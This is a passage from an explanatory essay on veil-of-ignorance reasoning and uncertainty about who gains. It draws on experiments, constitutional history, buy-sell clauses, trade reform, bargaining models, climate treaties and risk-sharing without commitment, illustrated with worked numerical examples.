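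Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, found instead that people were more likely to favour the worst-off when they didn't know their own position. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies using a tree-harvesting game. Each participant believed they were in a group of four people whose fields varied greatly in quality, but the other three were computer programs. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help those with the poorest fields or maximise the total harvest by helping those with the best. Some knew which field was theirs before choosing, while others found out afterwards.

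In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were significantly more likely to help the worst-off. Their odds were about nine times as high in the first study and between two and five times as high in the next three. The exception was the study that called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed them only as charts. This result fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that a veil works by prompting people to philosophise briefly, which may be harder when the principles aren't described in words.

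Weidinger and colleagues then tested whether participants stood by their choices once they knew their positions. After the game, they gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative cases were participants whose principle had helped them in the first round but would not help them in the next. Among these participants in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. Among those who had chosen to collect the most trees, only 29% of those behind the veil and 33% of those who had known their position kept that principle.

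The veil therefore made people more likely to keep one principle but not the other. The first result is also less impressive than it looks. Many people in the comparison group had presumably chosen to help the worst-off because they knew they were among them, so it is unsurprising that they changed their minds when they moved to a better field. The extra round was also hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by keeping their principle. In the last two studies, the veil had no significant effect on whether people kept their choice.

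Participants' explanations suggest a different motive from the one in the Mannheim experiment. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk explained 6.5%. But people gave these explanations after choosing, and those who have just helped the disadvantaged are likely to describe their choice as fair. The veil also increased support for the worst-off in a study where researchers told participants that the other players were programs, so participants had nobody else to be fair to.

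### Whether constitution-makers are behind a veil

In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let laboratory groups choose their own voting rules. The results were consistent with Buchanan and Tullock's model. But people who write real constitutions know far more about who will gain. Gerber and colleagues mention the economists Ticchi and Vindigni, who think the veil plays no role in practice and draw on the historian Charles Beard. Beard argued in 1913 that the framers of the US Constitution were protecting their own property.

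The votes at the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 give Beard some support. On 16 July, the delegates voted five states to four, with Massachusetts divided, for the compromise that gave each state an equal vote in the Senate. The large states of Virginia and Pennsylvania voted against it, while the small states of Delaware and New Jersey voted for it. Georgia was small too, but it expected to grow and sided with the large states. The Convention recorded votes only by state, so the economists Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt reconstructed how individual delegates voted. They found that the economic interests of delegates and their constituents helped predict how the delegates voted on particular clauses.

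Delegates to the Constitutional Convention could predict who would benefit from some decisions better than others. The political scientist Calvin Jillson argued that they divided by principle over the general design of the government and by state interest over matters such as representation, where they could see who would gain. They were also less certain where their families would stand in the future. George Mason of Virginia told the Convention that even the rich should care about the rights of the poor, because within a few years their descendants would be spread through the lowest classes.

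Political parties may not know who will win the next election. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg argued in 2003 that this uncertainty leads them to create strong constitutional courts. Such a court can strike down laws passed by the winner, so it gives each party some insurance against losing power.

Suppose a party values governing at 10 without such a court and 8 with one, and values being in opposition at 0 without a court and 5 with one. It will want the court if its chance of winning is below about 71%. If two parties have these values, both will support a court when each has between a 29% and 71% chance of winning. A party that thinks its chance is higher than 71% will oppose it.

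Ginsburg compared three Asian democracies. In South Korea, political camps of similar strength negotiated the 1987 constitution. None could count on winning the presidency, and they created a powerful court. In Mongolia, the former communist party dominated the drafting and expected to stay in power. It set up a weaker court, whose initial rulings parliament could reject. In Taiwan, the court remained cautious as long as one party was in control.

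Three countries are too few to establish a general rule. In 2014, Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg examined 204 countries from 1781 to 2011 and found that electoral competition helped explain when countries adopted constitutional review, while the spread of international norms did not. Such data do not measure how drafters judged their own chances of winning elections. Close competition might also lead to constitutional courts for the simpler reason that a strong opposition can refuse to sign a constitution without one.

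## Legal rules that hide who will gain

Legislators usually know more than constitution-makers about who will gain from their decisions, because they vote on particular taxes, salaries and crimes. Vermeule uses the term "veil rules" for legal rules that restrain self-interest by taking away some of this knowledge, leaving decision-makers unsure who will gain or lose. For example, an official who regulates the stock market may have to put her savings in a blind trust, so she cannot tell how her decisions will affect their value.

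Conflict-of-interest rules have the same purpose, but they work by ensuring that decision-makers know they will not gain. In 1791 the French Constituent Assembly, which was writing a constitution, barred its members from the first legislature elected under it, so they knew they would not personally hold any powers they gave that legislature. If they had instead decided to fill its seats by lot, they would have been behind a veil, because any of them might have drawn a seat.

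Vermeule finds four veil tactics in the US Constitution. Rules can require decisions to apply only to the future, to cover people in general, to last a long time or to take effect after a delay. He discusses lotteries separately, because the Constitution hardly uses them.

### General laws about the future

The Constitution forbids legislatures to punish people for acts that were legal at the time, or to increase the punishment for a crime afterwards. It also forbids bills of attainder, which punish particular people or groups without a trial. Vermeule uses three imaginary laws to show why a constitution needs both bans:

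- "Anyone who steals from now on shall die." Legislators do not know who will break this law, and the thief might be a friend.
- "Anyone who has ever stolen shall die." This is just as general, but legislators need only check that they and their allies have never stolen.
- "Anyone named Vermeule who steals from now on shall die." This concerns the future but threatens only one man.

Legislators can evade the requirement that laws be general by describing their target in general words, and courts have struggled to find a test that catches this. Courts could strike down any penalty on a class that nobody can enter or leave, but that might rule out a sensible licensing rule for epileptics who operate dangerous machinery. They could instead ask whether the legislature meant to punish, but then they would have to judge its motives. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that dealt only with former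 President Nixon's papers, reasoning that he was a "legitimate class of one". Vermeule calls the decision dubious.

Legislating before an event can hide who will benefit as well as who will suffer. If Congress settles the line of presidential succession before there is a vacancy, its members cannot easily tell whom the rule will favour. In 1886 Senator Sherman made a similar case for settling the electoral vote-counting rules early in a presidential term, when neither party could expect an advantage. But if a rule's wording is unclear, the people who later interpret it will know which reading helps their side.

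### Long-lasting rules

A rule that lasts for decades will affect its makers in circumstances they cannot foresee. Gouverneur Morris told the Philadelphia Convention that no delegate could be sure which state he or his children would live in the following year. Precedent can have a similar effect. Judges who protect a left-wing protester's speech may later have to protect a right-wing protester's. Senators who remove a president of the other party set a standard that their opponents can use against them.

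Vermeule doubts that this restrains people much, because they may care more about the present. Suppose a party gains 100 from a ruling today but has an even chance of losing 150 from it in twenty years. If the party discounts the future at 5% a year, that risk counts for only about 28 today.

Decision-makers can also avoid setting a precedent. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning to the circumstances of that case. Even a broad precedent may not last, because later judges or senators can overturn it or find reasons not to apply it. Decision-makers who expect their opponents to do that have little reason to show restraint now.

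### Delayed effect

Under the 27th Amendment, a law that changes congressional pay takes effect only after the next election to the House of Representatives. Madison introduced the amendment in 1789, but the states did not finish ratifying it until 1992. A representative who votes for a raise does not know whether she or a successor will receive it, though she will find out within two years.

Suppose the raise is $10,000 a year and the election is one year away. Over that year and the next two-year term, a representative with an even chance of re-election would expect $20,000 from an immediate raise but only $10,000 from a delayed one. With a 95% chance, the figures would be $29,000 and $19,000. The delay costs her a year of extra pay in either case, but it creates little uncertainty for a representative with a safe seat and none for the many senators whose six-year terms continue past the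 next House election.

Another clause of the Constitution bars members of Congress from taking a federal civil office before their current term ends if Congress created the office or raised its pay during that term. This makes it harder for a president to win a senator's vote by promising a new post, because the senator has to wait, and by then the president may have left office or have no further use for the senator. Congress has sometimes evaded the clause by cutting the office's pay back to its earlier level.

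### Lotteries and rotation

When a lottery assigns positions, the parties can't know their own until the draw, however much they know about everything else. American courts randomly select jury pools and panels of judges, and officials have awarded radio frequencies by lottery. The legal scholar John McGinnis proposed that randomly chosen lower-court judges sit on Supreme Court panels. Judges deciding which cases the Court should hear would then not know who would rule on them.

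A lottery fails if someone can rig the draw, demand another or trade places afterwards. People may also be reluctant to use a lottery. Vermeule cites the philosopher Jon Elster's view that we dislike admitting that reason cannot settle a question.

Rotation works differently, because the parties know that they will hold every role in turn. Vermeule treats this as a special case of long duration. Someone who will sometimes buy and sometimes sell has a reason to want contract law that is fair to both sides. Suppose two firms take turns chairing a committee for a year each. If the chair is powerful, the firm holding it gains 10 and the other firm loses 12, so over two years each firm would have a net loss of 2, and both should prefer a weak chair. But the firm that goes first will want a powerful chair if it discounts next year's losses by more than a sixth, or if it expects to change the rules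 before handing over.

### Divide-and-choose and buy-sell clauses

When two people share a cake, one can cut it and let the other choose. If the cutter does not know which piece she will get, she has a reason to make them equal. But suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, and she knows the chooser likes only chocolate. She can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser will take the first piece, and the cutter will get almost three-quarters of the cake.

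*Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) describes earlier work by Crawford, who showed that when one person divides and the other chooses, neither will envy the other's share, although the division may be unfair or wasteful. He proposed auctioning the role of cutter to make the division fairer, and preventing waste by letting the chooser reject the offer and receive a fair division instead.

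Many business partners sign a buy-sell clause, also known as a Texas shootout or shotgun clause. A partner who wants to separate names a price, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. The first partner does not know whether she will be the buyer or the seller until the other replies. Brooks and colleagues quote one agreement that allows up to 30 days for the reply.

Suppose Anna and Ben each own half of a firm that would be worth $1 million to either of them as sole owner. Anna names a price for a half share, and Ben chooses whether to buy her half or sell his at that price. A half share is worth $500,000, so if Ben can raise the money, any other price costs Anna the difference. If he can raise only $100,000, she can name a price just above that and he will have to sell.

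| Anna's price for a half share | Her gain or loss if Ben can pay | Her gain or loss if Ben has only $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $110,000 | Ben buys: −$390,000 | Ben sells: +$390,000 |
| $400,000 | Ben buys: −$100,000 | Ben sells: +$100,000 |
| $500,000 | Ben buys or sells: 0 | Ben sells: 0 |
| $600,000 | Ben sells: −$100,000 | Ben sells: −$100,000 |

The law blog New York Business Divorce (2017) describes a real case in which money decided the outcome even though the price was only $10,000. The partner who received the offer chose to buy, but the agreement also required repayment of about $500,000 that the company owed the other partner. He failed to complete the purchase in time, so the partner who had made the offer bought him out for the same $10,000. (The blog's author represented the winner.)

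The clause can also work badly when one owner knows more than the other about the firm's value. Suppose Ben runs the firm and knows whether a half share is worth $300,000 or $700,000, while Anna knows only that the two values are equally likely. If she names a price of $500,000, he will sell her his half if it is worth $300,000 and buy hers if it is worth $700,000, so she will lose $200,000 either way. In New York Business Divorce's *Interview with Professors Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier on Shotguns and Deadlocks* (2013), Landeo advises judges who order a buy-sell procedure to make the better-informed owner name the price.

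Partners rarely use these clauses voluntarily. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of members of a real estate trade association in which all 33 respondents had such clauses in their agreements, but 82% said they rarely or never used them. One possible reason is that an ordinary offer can be more profitable. Suppose a deadlocked firm will be worth $2 million if one partner owns all of it, and nothing otherwise. If Anna can make a single final offer, her best buy-sell price gives each partner $1 million, but offering Ben a token sum for his share could bring her nearly the full $2 million. In a laboratory experiment by Brooks and colleagues, participants largely avoided buy-sell offers, and some negotiations failed.

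The brewer Carlsberg also bypassed a buy-sell clause when it wanted full control of its Russian joint venture with Scottish & Newcastle. It joined Heineken in a bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle, which argued in arbitration that the bid broke the joint venture agreement. Scottish & Newcastle accepted the takeover in 2008 after months of costly negotiation.

### The costs of hiding information

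Vermeule warns that people who know less about who will gain may also know less about the decision itself. A regulator who used to work in an industry understands it but has friends there, while a neutral outsider has more to learn. If every law took effect ten years after it passed, legislators would find it hard to favour themselves, but every law would be ten years out of date from the start.

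Veil rules can also weaken the motive to act. Vermeule uses this to explain why the Constitution applies them more to Congress than to the president, because its framers feared an overactive legislature and wanted an energetic executive. This is an interpretation of the Constitution, and he does not measure whether veil rules make legislatures less active. The problem may be smaller in contract negotiations, since risk-averse firms with equal chances of winning a race still want insurance against losing it.

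### Deliberately uncertain law

Uncertain law can hide consequences from citizens instead of lawmakers. In *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, Feldman and Lifshitz (2011) argue that such uncertainty is sometimes useful. People who know exactly how much debt a bankruptcy court will cancel may borrow recklessly. Employers who know exactly how the law defines an employee may rearrange jobs to avoid paying benefits. People who know exactly what they will receive for donating an organ may come to see the gift as a sale.

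Feldman and Lifshitz asked 438 Israeli adults to imagine hiring an accountant, either as an employee or as a contractor. The first group was told nothing about legal savings. The second was told that hiring a contractor would save 5,000 shekels a month unless a court decided that the accountant was really an employee. The third was also told that the court was 80% likely to decide this, and the fourth was told that they could save 1,000 shekels for certain.

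| Legal saving from hiring a contractor | Own preference for an employee | Preference expected of most others |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 63 | 62 |
| 5,000 shekels, odds unknown | 59 | 49 |
| 5,000 shekels, 20% chance of keeping it | 59 | 46 |
| 1,000 shekels, certain | 47 | 41 |

The last two savings have the same average value, but only the certain one significantly affected what people said they would do themselves. However, participants expected uncertain savings to influence others, so they may have been describing their own motives too favorably. They also had no money at stake.

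Feldman and Lifshitz acknowledge that uncertain law may cause more lawsuits and leave weaker parties unsure of their rights. Employers who often go to court can learn how judges tend to rule. Uncertainty also defeats the purpose of a law meant to steer behaviour, such as a tax break for investing in a poor region.

The effects of legal uncertainty also depend on how the law imposes penalties. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* finds that greater uncertainty about the law or the facts makes risk-neutral people worse off if larger violations bring higher penalties or a greater chance of enforcement. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* argues that an uncertain standard can improve incentives for people with unusually high or low compliance costs, but worsens them for people in the middle.

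### Agreements among a few informed rivals

General wording does little to hide who will gain when there are only a few parties and they know a lot about one another. A rule that any firm with a working prototype must share its design sounds general, but if only one firm is close to having a prototype, the rule is almost as specific as one that names the firm. Vague wording is no better, because well-advised rivals will study how it might apply to them, and self-serving bias will encourage each to read it in its own favour.

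Delaying a rule's start can make agreement easier if the lead is likely to change hands. A firm with a 90% chance of leading next year may have only a 60% chance of leading in five years, so it should find a rule that starts in five years easier to accept. But if the race is for a single prize, someone may have won it by then. Long duration and rotation also help little unless the parties expect to keep dealing with one another.

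A lottery creates uncertainty even when one side is ahead, but that side must agree to take part. In the race for 10,000 units, the firm with a 90% chance of winning valued racing at 3,981 units. It would value a coin toss for the prize at only 100, so it will refuse the toss. Lotteries are more promising for questions where neither side has an advantage to give up, such as whose laboratory should be inspected first.

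Divide-and-choose could also work for some terms. One firm could draft two sets of inspection duties and let the other choose which to accept. This would not work for the race itself, because the firm that is behind cannot choose to be ahead. It would also fail if the weaker firm could afford only one of the options, as in Ben's case.

Somebody must apply the agreement after the parties learn their positions. Reich (2016) observes in *Incomplete Designs* that reformers often leave such decisions to institutions that have the biases the reforms are meant to correct. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations gives rights to foreigners under arrest because local authorities may treat them unfairly. But in the United States, state and local governments must help put those rights into practice, and they have repeatedly failed to do so adequately. Rivals could reduce this risk by choosing an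 outside arbiter while the race is still even. They could also schedule a review of the rules, as some arms treaties do, but by the time of the review each side may know which changes would help it.

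## When uncertainty about the winners prevents agreement

A group can vote down a rule that most of its members would have supported if they had known how it would affect them. Fernandez and Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that this can happen even when every voter is rational and indifferent to risk. Their main example is a country deciding whether to open to foreign trade.

### A reform that loses although most people would gain

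Suppose 100 people vote on the reform. Forty work in export industries and will each gain 0.2. The other 60 work in industries that tariffs protect. Twenty of them will move into exporting and also gain 0.2 each, while the remaining 40 will each lose 0.2. Nobody can tell in advance who will move, so each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining and a two-in-three chance of losing, for an expected loss of 0.067. All 60 therefore vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 votes to 40.

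If the 20 future exporters knew they would gain, they would vote with the other winners, and the reform would pass by 60 to 40. The winners would gain 12 in total and the losers would lose 8. Under uncertainty, no one can tell the 20 apart from the rest of a group that mostly expects to lose, and a majority vote takes no account of how much each voter stands to gain.

The veil in this example covers only the protected workers. If all 100 people were equally unsure of their positions, each would have a 60% chance of gaining and an expected gain of 0.04, so everyone would vote for the reform. Buchanan and Tullock had this kind of shared uncertainty in mind. The reform fails because 40 of the winners already know they will win, which leaves everyone else with worse odds.

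Compensating the losers could win support for the reform. Suppose every winner promises to pay 0.14 into a fund for them. Each winner still gains 0.06, and each loser receives 0.21, which turns a loss of 0.2 into a gain of 0.01. Everyone should now vote for the reform. But once it has passed, the 60 winners have enough votes to abolish the fund. Fernandez and Rodrik warn of this problem, and protected workers who foresee it will vote against the reform.

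Uncertainty can also help a reform pass. In a second example, 10 people are sure to gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but nobody knows who, so each expects to gain 0.015. The reform passes unanimously, but once the 70 discover that they have lost, they can vote to repeal it. A rejected reform is not reconsidered in this way, because the country never learns who would have gained. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this kind of uncertainty favours the status quo over time. Voters who expect a repeal may also reject the reform at the outset, because a temporary benefit is not worth the costs of changing jobs.

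They point to Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of businesses that later defended the policy. These cases fit the model, but a comment published under the same title, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), offers another explanation. It argues that a reform encourages people to move into the activities it favours, and that they then vote to keep it even if they would have rejected it with full knowledge beforehand. Later support is therefore weak evidence that a majority would have backed the reform at the start had they known its effects.

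### Why a longer deal can take longer to reach

When rules will last for decades, it can be hard to predict who will gain from them, but the parties also have more reason to fight over the terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this second effect with two states that must choose between two possible agreements before they can start cooperating.

Suppose two firms would gain a total of 1 unit a year by cooperating. One possible contract gives 0.6 to the first firm and 0.4 to the second, and the other reverses the shares. Until they sign, each firm loses 0.5 a year. Each can accept the smaller share at any time or wait for its rival to do so.

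Waiting costs a firm 0.9 a year: the 0.5 it is losing and the 0.4 it could have had by giving in. If the rival gives in first, the firm gets an extra 0.2 a year for as long as the contract lasts. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent 0.2 a year is worth 2 units today, and at 2% it is worth 10. In the equilibrium where both hold out, each firm's yearly chance of giving in is just high enough to make waiting worthwhile for the other. The average delay, in years, is

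delay = d / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)),

where d is the difference between a firm's shares under the two contracts, r is the discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are the firms' yearly losses without a deal. The firms take 1.1 years on average to agree at a discount rate of 10%, and 5.6 years at 2%. A fixed term shortens the wait, because the better contract is then worth less.

Patience can make an agreement harder to reach, but it also makes firms more likely to keep one they have signed. A firm that cares about the future has more to lose if cheating ends the cooperation.

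The result depends on the firms having only two contracts to choose from. If they could split the gains in any proportion and knew each other's costs, most bargaining models predict that they would agree at once. Even with two contracts, there are equilibria in which one firm gives in immediately. Long delays can return when firms have private information, because a firm may hold out to show that delay costs it little.

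A firm also has to know which contract it prefers. Evenly matched firms do not know this if the contracts refer only to "the winner" and "the loser". The danger is greater when contracts name the parties or include terms, such as inspection duties, that one of them would find easier to meet.

Fearon finds some support for his argument in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round, negotiators made the decisive concessions in 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Border disputes can also last for decades, whereas central banks often agree quickly on short-term action to stabilise a currency. These comparisons are loose, because border disputes and currency interventions differ in many ways besides how long the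 settlement will last. Fearon acknowledges that complexity and domestic politics also delay agreements, and that patience is hard to measure.

One of his cases suggests that a government may also hold out because it thinks it knows who will win. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, was willing to wait for this reason. He wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return.

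### When both sides expect to win

If the two firms racing for 10,000 units each overestimate their chances of winning, each will demand at least what it thinks the race is worth to it. The surplus the firms perceive is the prize minus both minimum demands. For risk-neutral firms, the figures below ignore the loser's single unit.

| Each firm's estimate of its own chance | Surplus, logarithmic utility | Surplus, square-root utility | Surplus, risk-neutral |
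|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 4,900 | 0 |
| 60% | 9,498 | 2,704 | −2,000 |
| 70% | 8,738 | 116 | −4,000 |
| 80% | 6,830 | −2,864 | −6,000 |
| 90% | 2,038 | −6,236 | −8,000 |
| 95% | −2,619 | −8,069 | −9,000 |

With logarithmic utility, a sharing deal remains possible until each firm puts its own chance of winning above about 92.5%. With square-root utility the limit is about 70%, and risk-neutral firms that are at all optimistic will prefer to race. Confidence is less of an obstacle when only one firm has it. If one firm with logarithmic utility is 99% sure of winning, a deal is still possible as long as its rival puts its own chance below about 74%.

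Here news can make agreement easier, the reverse of its usual effect. Suppose two such firms each believe they have a 95% chance of winning, and a public test then convinces both that the odds are 80 to 20. No deal was possible before the test, but afterwards there is a surplus of 8,409 units. The test revealed much about the firms' positions, but it also removed a disagreement that was a greater obstacle to agreement than uneven odds.

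When the gamble is small, slight optimism is enough to cancel out caution. In *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, Dickinson gives the example of someone with square-root utility who faces even odds of receiving 100 or 200. This person would settle for about 146. If they believe the chance of the larger sum is 54%, they hold out for 150, as an unbiased person indifferent to risk would.

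To test which force matters more, Dickinson had 63 pairs bargain over $2 in each of 15 rounds. In some rounds, pairs that failed to agree earned nothing, and they failed to agree 18% of the time. In other rounds, if a pair failed to agree, a computer divided the money using random draws centred on an equal split. Pairs failed to agree in 58% of these rounds when the draws varied little and 61% when they varied a lot.

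Bargainers were more optimistic when the draws were less predictable. On average, the two sides together expected about $2.18 from the $2 when the draws varied little, and $2.35 when they varied a lot. Optimistic pairs were significantly more likely to end in dispute, while risk aversion had no significant effect. The stakes were tiny and participants were only mildly risk-averse, so the experiment cannot show that insurance would matter little in a race for an enormous prize. It does show that greater uncertainty, which ought to make a deal more attractive to cautious people, also allows more wishful thinking.

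Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, changed people's confidence directly by giving 190 participants in Lausanne either an easy or a hard general knowledge quiz. People who find a quiz easy tend to overestimate how well they did compared with others, because they forget that the others found it easy too. Pairs then had ten minutes to divide 39 Swiss francs if their average rank was high, or 20 francs if it was low. Both members knew which of them had done better, and they got nothing if they failed to agree.

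Bargaining failed in 15% of pairs after the easy quiz (about seven pairs) and 4% after the hard one (about two). All the failures after the easy quiz were among pairs with the smaller sum, 28% of whom never agreed. A small sum meant that the pair had done badly overall, and confident participants may have blamed their partners. They felt entitled to more than half and made few concessions. This is closer to the self-serving judgments of fairness in the motorcycle case than to overconfidence about winning.

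### Climate treaties before and after learning who benefits

Economists who study environmental treaties have asked whether countries should negotiate before or after scientists establish which countries will suffer most from pollution. In their models, all countries benefit when one cuts its pollution, so each is tempted to stay out of the treaty and leave the cuts to others. A treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

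Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argue for negotiating early. Countries look more alike before the uncertainty is resolved, which makes it easier for them to form a coalition. Better scientific information may therefore make the world worse off.

The model has three countries. Suppose that each unit of pollution cut by any country is worth 1 to the first country, 2 to the second and 3 to the third. Each country's cost is half the square of its own cuts. Treaty members choose the cuts that maximise their combined payoff.

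| Payoff to each country | Benefit rate 1 | Benefit rate 2 | Benefit rate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three join | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| This country stays out and the other two join | 10.5 | 18 | 22.5 |
| No treaty | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| All three join, with side payments | 11 | 19 | 24 |

If the countries know their rates, the first will stay out, since it would bear a third of the cuts for little benefit. The other two will not continue alone, because the second would get 9.5 from a two-country treaty but 10 with no treaty. No other pair is stable either, so the three end up with a total of 29 instead of 54.

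Suppose the three countries decide whether to join before they learn their rates, and set their cuts afterwards. Each country is equally likely to have any of the rates, so it expects 18 from joining and 17 from staying out, and all three join. If they had to set their cuts without ever learning the rates, joining and staying out would both be worth 18. The early treaty would then depend on the assumption that indifferent countries join.

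The last row of the table shows how side payments change the result. Once everyone knows the rates, the third country can pay 11 units to the first and 1 to the second. Each country is then better off inside the treaty than outside it, so waiting has done no harm.

*International environmental agreements under uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2012) extends this model to any number of countries and varies what the countries are unsure about. The table compares total payoffs when countries learn this before joining, after joining but before setting their cuts, or never.

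| What countries are unsure about | Side payments | Best timing |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits most | No | Never learning, with four or more countries; learning before joining is worst |
| Who benefits most | Yes | Never learning, with four to nine countries; learning before joining, with ten or more |
| How much everyone benefits | Not needed | Learning before or after joining, equally |
| Who has the highest costs | No | Joining first and learning afterwards |
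| Who has the highest costs | Yes | Learning before or after joining, equally |

If countries will learn the facts before they set their cuts, joining before the news is therefore better than joining after it only if the news reveals differences in their benefits or costs and they cannot pay one another. News about how much everyone benefits gives no country a new reason to leave. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 for all three countries or 3 for all three. All three join in either case, and they average 22.5 each if they can adjust their cuts to the true rate, compared with 18 if they cannot.

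Finus and Pintassilgo find that when a large group of countries can use side payments, the gains from combining very different countries can support a bigger treaty. They also find that ignorance is sometimes best of all, because countries that stay outside a treaty and don't know their own rates all make the same cuts, which costs less in total than an uneven mixture.

Other models disagree about whether the timing of negotiations matters. Kolstad's *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (2003) describes a 1998 model by Carsten Helm in which two countries cooperate while they look identical and stop once they know how they differ. This result matches Na and Shin's, but two countries are too few to generalise from. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* extends Na and Shin's model to any number of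 countries and finds that timing makes no significant difference.

Kolstad's own model, from a draft that preceded an article published in 2007, has mixed results. Each country either cuts its pollution or does not. It gains only a fraction of what one country's cuts cost, so a treaty is worthwhile only with enough members. If the fraction is 0.3, four members will cut, since 4 × 0.3 is more than 1, but three will not. Each of the four stays because the treaty would collapse if any of them left.

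Suppose the fraction has a 10% chance of being 0.3 and a 90% chance of being 0.11. If the countries never find out which it is, they act on the average of 0.129, and the stable treaty has eight members. If they will find out after joining, treaties of four and ten members are both stable, so the prospect of learning can shrink or enlarge the treaty. When the two values are equally likely, the average is 0.205, and the stable treaty has five members without learning and four with it.

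Kolstad finds the same treaty sizes when each country has its own uncertain fraction, the case where a veil ought to help most. But the countries in this model have only one chance to join, always before they learn anything, so the result does not test whether they would do better to wait before negotiating.

### The value of waiting

Parties that sign early may commit to terms based on expectations that turn out to be wrong. Kolstad cites a study by Frankel and Rockett, who used ten economic models to examine what happens when governments coordinate their economic policies while unsure how the world economy works. They found that governments relying on the wrong model could end up much worse off than with no agreement. Kolstad also cites the economist Richard Cooper, who studied treaties against infectious diseases and concluded that countries were unlikely to cooperate systematically until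 they had largely resolved their uncertainty about the benefits.

Waiting is most valuable when a mistake would be hard to undo. Suppose a contract requires each of two firms to spend 40 units on equipment that nobody else will buy. The equipment has an even chance of earning each firm 100 units, and otherwise it will be useless. Signing today is worth 10 units to each firm on average. If they wait a year to find out, they can sign only when the equipment works, which is worth 30 on average.

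But in the same year, the firms may also learn which of them is ahead, and the leader may then refuse to sign. If s is the probability that both will still accept the contract, waiting is worth 30s, which is more than 10 only if s is above one third. The same test often shows both whether a technology works and who is winning, so firms cannot always wait to learn one without learning the other.

The effects of delay can be irreversible too. Kolstad notes that pollution that stays in the atmosphere is a reason to act sooner, while spending on equipment that has no other use is a reason to act later. In 2001, President George W. Bush cited incomplete scientific knowledge as a reason to oppose the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and the European Commission warned that delay could increase the eventual damage.

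The firms could also sign now and agree to buy the equipment only if it passes a test. They would then have the 30 units without the risk of losing the deal. Countries do something similar when they join a treaty first and set their cuts after learning more. This requires the firms to describe the test in advance and trust whoever runs it. If something happens that the contract does not cover, they will have to negotiate again, and by then they may know who stands to gain.

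## Whether an early agreement holds once the winner is known

An agreement to share a prize protects the loser only if the winner pays. When two evenly matched firms agree to split a prize of 10,000 units, each is glad to promise 5,000 because it may lose and need the money. By the time the payment is due, the winner knows it doesn't need the money, so the uncertainty that made the deal attractive is gone.

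Risk aversion no longer gives the winner a reason to pay either, because the choice is now between a sure 10,000 and a sure 5,000. Economists use the term "limited commitment" for situations in which each party can break a promise once they would be better off breaking it than keeping it.

### When the winner will pay

A party keeps its promise as long as

one-time gain from leaving ≤ discounted value of staying + penalty for leaving.

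Suppose the two firms also cooperate on other products, which will earn each of them 20 units a year starting next year. If a unit next year is worth 0.9 units today, that income is worth 20 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or 180 units today. A firm that breaks the contract loses this income and pays a fine of 100 units, so breaking the contract costs it 280 units.

The winner owes the loser half the prize. A winner of 400 units pays the 200 owed, but a winner of 10,000 leaves rather than pay 5,000. The winner breaks the contract whenever the prize is above 560 units, so the loser goes unpaid in the cases where the most is owed.

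The firms could instead promise only what the winner will hand over. With a prize of 10,000 and a payment of 280, an even race is worth about 1,650 units to a firm with logarithmic utility, compared with 100 without a deal. With square-root utility, its value rises from 2,550 to about 3,330. In both cases, the firms get just under a third of the benefit of an equal split, with less than 6% of the payment an equal split would require.

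### Partial sharing between repeat players

People who will face the same gamble again have another reason to pay, because a winner who leaves the agreement loses their insurance against future losses. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, studies two people who divide a fixed total every period and cannot make binding commitments. The worst either can do to the other is stop sharing for good.

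In a version of one of his examples, two firms compete for 100 units every year at even odds. Each firm's utility is the square root of what it receives, and it gives next year's utility half the weight of this year's. If the winner shares equally, its utility is 7.07 this year and every later year, a discounted total of 14.1. If it keeps everything, its utility is 10 this year and averages 5 a year afterwards, a discounted total of 15. Equal sharing therefore fails, because the winner does better by leaving the agreement.

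The winner will honor a less generous contract. If it keeps 64 units and hands over 36, it has a utility of 8 this year and expects an average of 7 a year from then on. That also comes to 15, so it is just willing to pay. Before the winner is known, the contract is worth 49 units a year to each firm, compared with 25 for no sharing and 50 for equal sharing. The firms therefore get 96% of the possible gain even though neither can commit to anything. If they weighted next year at least 59% as heavily as this year, they could share equally.

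Kocherlakota shows that sharing is easier to sustain when people are more patient or more averse to risk. Risk aversion helps because the winner still faces future gambles, which sharing insures against.

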